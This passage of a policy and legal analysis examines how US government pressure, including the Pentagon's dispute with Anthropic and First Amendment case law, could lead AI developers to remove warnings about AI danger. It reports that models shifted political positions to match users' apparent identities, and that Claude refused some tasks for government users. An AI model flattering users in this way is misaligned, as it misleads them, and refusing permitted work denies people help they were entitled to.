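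An output filter doesn't change the model, but it is clumsy. One that blocked every answer containing "loss of control" would remove Answer B, but also advice about driving on ice. A more sophisticated filter could rewrite the answer before it reached the analyst, who would have no way of knowing. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether training, a system prompt or a filter produced a model's political behaviour.

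### Warnings that disappear without an order

A model might start to treat AI danger as a political topic without its developer adding a new rule. Under one of the traits that Anthropic has used in training, Claude should not offer personal opinions on "controversial political and social topics". The examples given are abortion, gun control, political parties, immigration and social justice, and AI danger is not among them. If the people and models that grade Claude's answers began to classify AI danger as such a topic, the trait would apply to it too, even though nobody had decided to remove warnings about it.

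Applied carefully, the trait would do little harm. Under it, Claude should provide information and discuss different perspectives, which rules out Answer C and allows Answer B. But Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid "unsolicited political opinions", and a hurried grader might not distinguish an unsolicited opinion about AI from an unsolicited fact.

Warnings could also disappear for only some users. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk before asking a political question. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no other users. Grok accommodated only conservatives, while OpenAI's GPT accommodated all users. On the nonpolitical question of pineapple on pizza, all of the systems shared the user's opinion.

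If AI danger becomes a similarly partisan subject, a model might warn an analyst who sounds like a Democrat and reassure one who sounds like a Republican. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests would probably miss this, because both judge answers to single prompts and not how a model adapts over a conversation. Timoneda also compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3 on abortion. The newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position stayed about the same, so a test that reported only the average would have missed the change.

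On climate change, by contrast, five of the six systems kept the same position for every user, and Grok conceded the most to sceptics. This is encouraging for Answer A, since it suggests that most developers can keep a subject factual after it has become partisan, but less so for Answer B, because the models have no comparable scientific consensus about AI to rely on.

There is no sign so far that developers have trained models to play down the danger of AI when asked about it. Kauk collected models' answers in November 2026, more than fifteen months after the procurement order, and found no clear relationship between a model's release date and its estimate of the risk. However, Kauk used no system prompt, so the survey would have missed an instruction that a developer adds only for federal customers.

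## The government's dispute with Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. This is the clearest case of officials describing a position on AI safety as ideology and then penalising the company that held it. But the dispute was about contract terms and public statements. When they announced the penalties, neither Trump nor Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained about anything Claude had told a user.

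### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out the two uses. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on those two uses.

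Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons. He thought Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal missions on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His point about reliability resembles advice a model might give the analyst with the payments plan, such as having a person approve large transfers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created mainly to guard against sabotage, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger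 to national security or as essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

Trump posted his order the next afternoon. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies up to six months to phase out Claude, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

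### "Ideological whims"

Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives. He promised that the armed forces would never be hostage to "the ideological whims of Big Tech" and that the Pentagon would move to a "more patriotic service". The memo on effective altruism that circulated in the White House that September repeated an attack that a cabinet member had already made.

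Hegseth applied the same label to both limits, and it is partly fair. Anthropic told the court that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values", and whether a government should conduct mass surveillance of its citizens is plainly a question of values. But whether Claude can reliably identify a target is a technical question, which the Pentagon could test.

The limits also appeal to people who have little in common with effective altruists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic.

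Political coding is the first step towards removing a warning, and the president and the official who controls the largest federal AI contracts clearly took it. They did not take the second step, since neither man mentioned the procurement order or its neutrality principles, although "woke" is in the order's title. They relied on supply-chain law instead, and they wanted permission to use Claude in more ways.

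### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes.

| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, Northern California | Anthropic is likely to win | Suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court | Refused to suspend the other designation | The Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic |
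| 27 August | Northern California | The government unlawfully retaliated against protected speech | Permanent injunction |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 | The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force |

In March the California judge, Rita Lin, called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

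Lin's August ruling gives the fullest account of the dispute. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties without the speech.

Lin had unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet officials kept discussing work with Anthropic, which is an unusual way to treat a suspected saboteur. On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very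 close here." In April the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model.

The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later conceded that the company had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it. It was left arguing that it could no longer trust Anthropic. At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

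Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. She did not rule on Anthropic's separate claim of viewpoint discrimination, which occurs when the government treats speech differently depending on the opinion it expresses. This omission matters because a developer challenging a neutrality rule would probably make the same claim.

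The D.C. Circuit considered a different designation under a broader statute. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that excluding the company had harmed it. But he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas also wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's insults "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful.

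Katsas's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It doesn't explain why Trump banned Claude at agencies with no combat role, or why Hegseth told contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic, an order the government later admitted had no basis in the statute. Lin was reviewing those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's own exclusion. Both judges could be largely right, because the refusal may explain the exclusion while anger at public criticism may explain the broader measures.

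The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed both Katsas and Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, so the split isn't simply partisan either. She thought the statute did not authorise the designation, so she never reached the free speech question.

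On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, as *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports. That argument is surprising, because the ruling lets the Pentagon treat an American company's safety restrictions as a supply-chain risk. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

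The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* says that, for now, contractors have to treat the exclusion as binding on defence work despite the California injunction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that in practice the government needed only one court victory.

### Should elected officials or vendors decide?

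The government's main argument is that a company shouldn't be able to forbid a military use that Congress has left lawful, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". After the D.C. Circuit's decision, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

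They have a point, because if every supplier set its own limits, a commander might have to remember which software would refuse which order. Michael also told the California court that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to request them. Commanders would not want to make that call during a missile attack.

All of this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. Henderson objected that a contractor must now "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

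The argument about democracy also doesn't justify removing warnings. A model that gives Answer B, the forecast about losing control of more advanced AI, leaves the decision with the analyst, whereas a refusal to do a task takes a decision away from an official. Officials accountable to voters for a payments system have especially strong reason to want to know what could go wrong with it.

### Could the ruling reach a model's answers?

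Most of the case concerns what customers may do with Claude, but part of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning concerns how Anthropic trained it. The broader statute covers the risk that "any person" may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive was irrelevant. The judges cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. Some of those refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic later resolved that problem.

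In California, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Michael's memo also warned of "hidden biases". These phrases are even closer to the procurement order's ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments.

A hostile official could try to combine the two. If Anthropic trained Claude to volunteer warnings about AI agents, the official could call this manipulation and, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, would not have to prove that Anthropic meant any harm.

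The official would still have to show a risk to national security that less drastic measures could not handle. That would be difficult, because Katsas was concerned that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Claude would have reviewed the payments plan as asked and added a paragraph of warning, which doesn't disable anything. The ruling therefore threatens refusals far more than warnings.

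A Trump-aligned think tank has nonetheless used Anthropic's public warnings against it, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The think tank urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to the company's own statements about the threat that advanced AI poses to the world. A cautious company might conclude that its warnings could be quoted against it in court.

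Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies argued in a brief to Lin that the penalties could "chill open deliberation" among the people who understand the technology best. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Yet Amodei called for a slowdown that September, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic was in force. There is no sign that the company changed what Claude tells users about AI danger, or that any official asked it to. A smaller developer that depends on federal contracts might have been more cautious.

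### Buying a model without warnings

Under the First Amendment, the government has a lot of freedom when it chooses a product for its own staff, less when it punishes a contractor for its opinions, and the least when it regulates what a company may offer the public. None of the leading Supreme Court cases concerns a chatbot, so it takes some guesswork to apply them to Answer B or to Answer C, which calls for slowing AI development.

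An agency can probably order a model that gives neither answer. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning clinics on the condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion within the funded programme. The government may pay for one activity without paying for another, so an agency could ask for a payments reviewer that considers only the plan it is given. The First Amendment doesn't require the government to buy good advice, though this request might be foolish and might conflict with the procurement order's own duty of truthfulness.

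The agency has much less power over the version everybody else uses. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned groups that received federal money to fight AIDS. Congress required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court struck the requirement down. The Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

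A demand that a developer delete Answer B from its public model as a condition of a federal contract looks very similar, as does a demand that the company publicly call AI danger a hoax. The case would also protect Answer C, since its protection doesn't depend on whether the opinion is sensible.

The difficulty is that post-training changes the model itself. The government could say that it only wants a neutral product and the developer is choosing to sell the same product to everyone. A court would probably ask whether a separate federal version was practical, and a developer could point to Anthropic's Claude Gov models.

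### Punishing the company that made it

The main case on contractors is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and criticised its board in the local press, and the board ended his contract. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, although judges must weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer.

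If an agency dropped a developer because its chief executive gave speeches about losing control of AI, the developer could rely on *Umbehr*. Bidders are in a weaker position because the Court did not decide whether the same protection covers companies with no existing relationship with the government.

Unlike a speech, Answer B is part of the work the developer delivers. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If a court extended that reasoning to contractors, the agency could treat an unwanted paragraph like any other unsatisfactory work. A developer would then have more protection for a newspaper article warning about AI than for a model that gives a federal analyst the same warning.

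Lin thought that the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply to Anthropic, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. It had barred the company from all federal work and tried to cut it off from private customers. She added that Anthropic would win even if the test did apply.

Katsas's ruling suggests that a more careful official could put a neutrality term in the contract, wait for the developer to refuse it, and then end the relationship because of the refusal. Following Katsas's reasoning, the government would say that the dispute was contractual and had nothing to do with speech.

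That shouldn't work as easily for Answer B as it did for the Pentagon. "All lawful uses" governs what the customer may do, but a developer that refused a term barring its model from ever mentioning loss of control would be refusing a restriction on its product's content. If the term applied to the public version, the AIDS funding case would still be an obstacle.

### Pressure without a written rule

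An official might instead put pressure on a company informally. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator had pressed insurers to drop it and hinted that she would overlook unrelated violations if they did. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a company or try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to suppress speech they dislike.

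It would be a strong case under *Vullo* if an official told a developer that its next model would get through export controls more easily should the public version stop volunteering Answer B or Answer C. Trump's posts calling AI danger a hoax would not be enough on their own, because a president may express an opinion. They would be stronger evidence if somebody attached a threat to them.

Proving the threat is harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people said that federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. They lost because they could not show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible. The analyst who never received Answer B would have the same problem. The developer would know what the official had said, but it would also be the party most anxious to keep its contracts. Even plaintiffs who win on the principle may receive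 little compensation. A lower court later held that the New York regulator was immune from the gun group's claim for damages.

### Regulating what the public hears

The government's legal position is weakest when it tells companies what their public products must say. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it chooses what to include in a feed, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices to improve ideological balance.

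A law ordering public chatbots to stop giving Answer C would closely fit that description, since the answer is an opinion about policy. Under the procurement order, however, Answer C is the easiest answer to remove. A law against Answer B would also be hard to defend, because Answer B accurately summarizes what researchers expect and so deceives nobody.

The main uncertainty is whether a chatbot's answer counts as anybody's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI system. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

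A developer has a better claim if it can show that it shaped the answer deliberately, for example with written guidelines about AI danger. But those guidelines could also count as proof of intent under the procurement order, so the developer may want to emphasise its editorial choices in court and play them down in its federal paperwork.

### Missouri's letters and the "truthful outputs" policy

A state official has already tried to police chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies train their models.

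The legal theory was weak because a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a user who asks for an opinion has little reason to complain about getting one. Bailey also objected to a chatbot that had stayed out of politics by refusing to produce a ranking.

But a letter like this can be effective even without a good theory behind it, because the company still has to hire lawyers, search its records and consider whether the answer is worth the trouble. An attorney general who believed that AI danger was a hoax could send the same letter about Answer B. The company could point out that it had accurately reported a survey of researchers, or go to court before handing anything over, but dropping the paragraph would be cheaper. The liberal group Media Matters went to court when the attorney general of Texas demanded its records, and in May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order blocking that demand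 as probable retaliation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might also get involved. On 11 December 2025, the day the budget office issued its procurement memorandum, Trump signed an order directed at state AI laws. He told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. His main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.

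This policy could protect a warning. If a state ordered developers to remove Answer B, they could argue that the state was making them alter a truthful output. The policy could equally be used against a state that required chatbots to warn users about AI, if federal officials decided the warning was false. The FTC would have limited power to settle the matter, because a policy statement is not a law and the agency's authority over deception mainly concerns misleading claims to consumers.

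The outcome would then depend on what officials count as truthful. They could dispute the forecast that AI may escape human control, but they could hardly deny that some researchers have made it. A developer that wants legal protection for Answer B should therefore make sure the answer attributes the forecast to those researchers.
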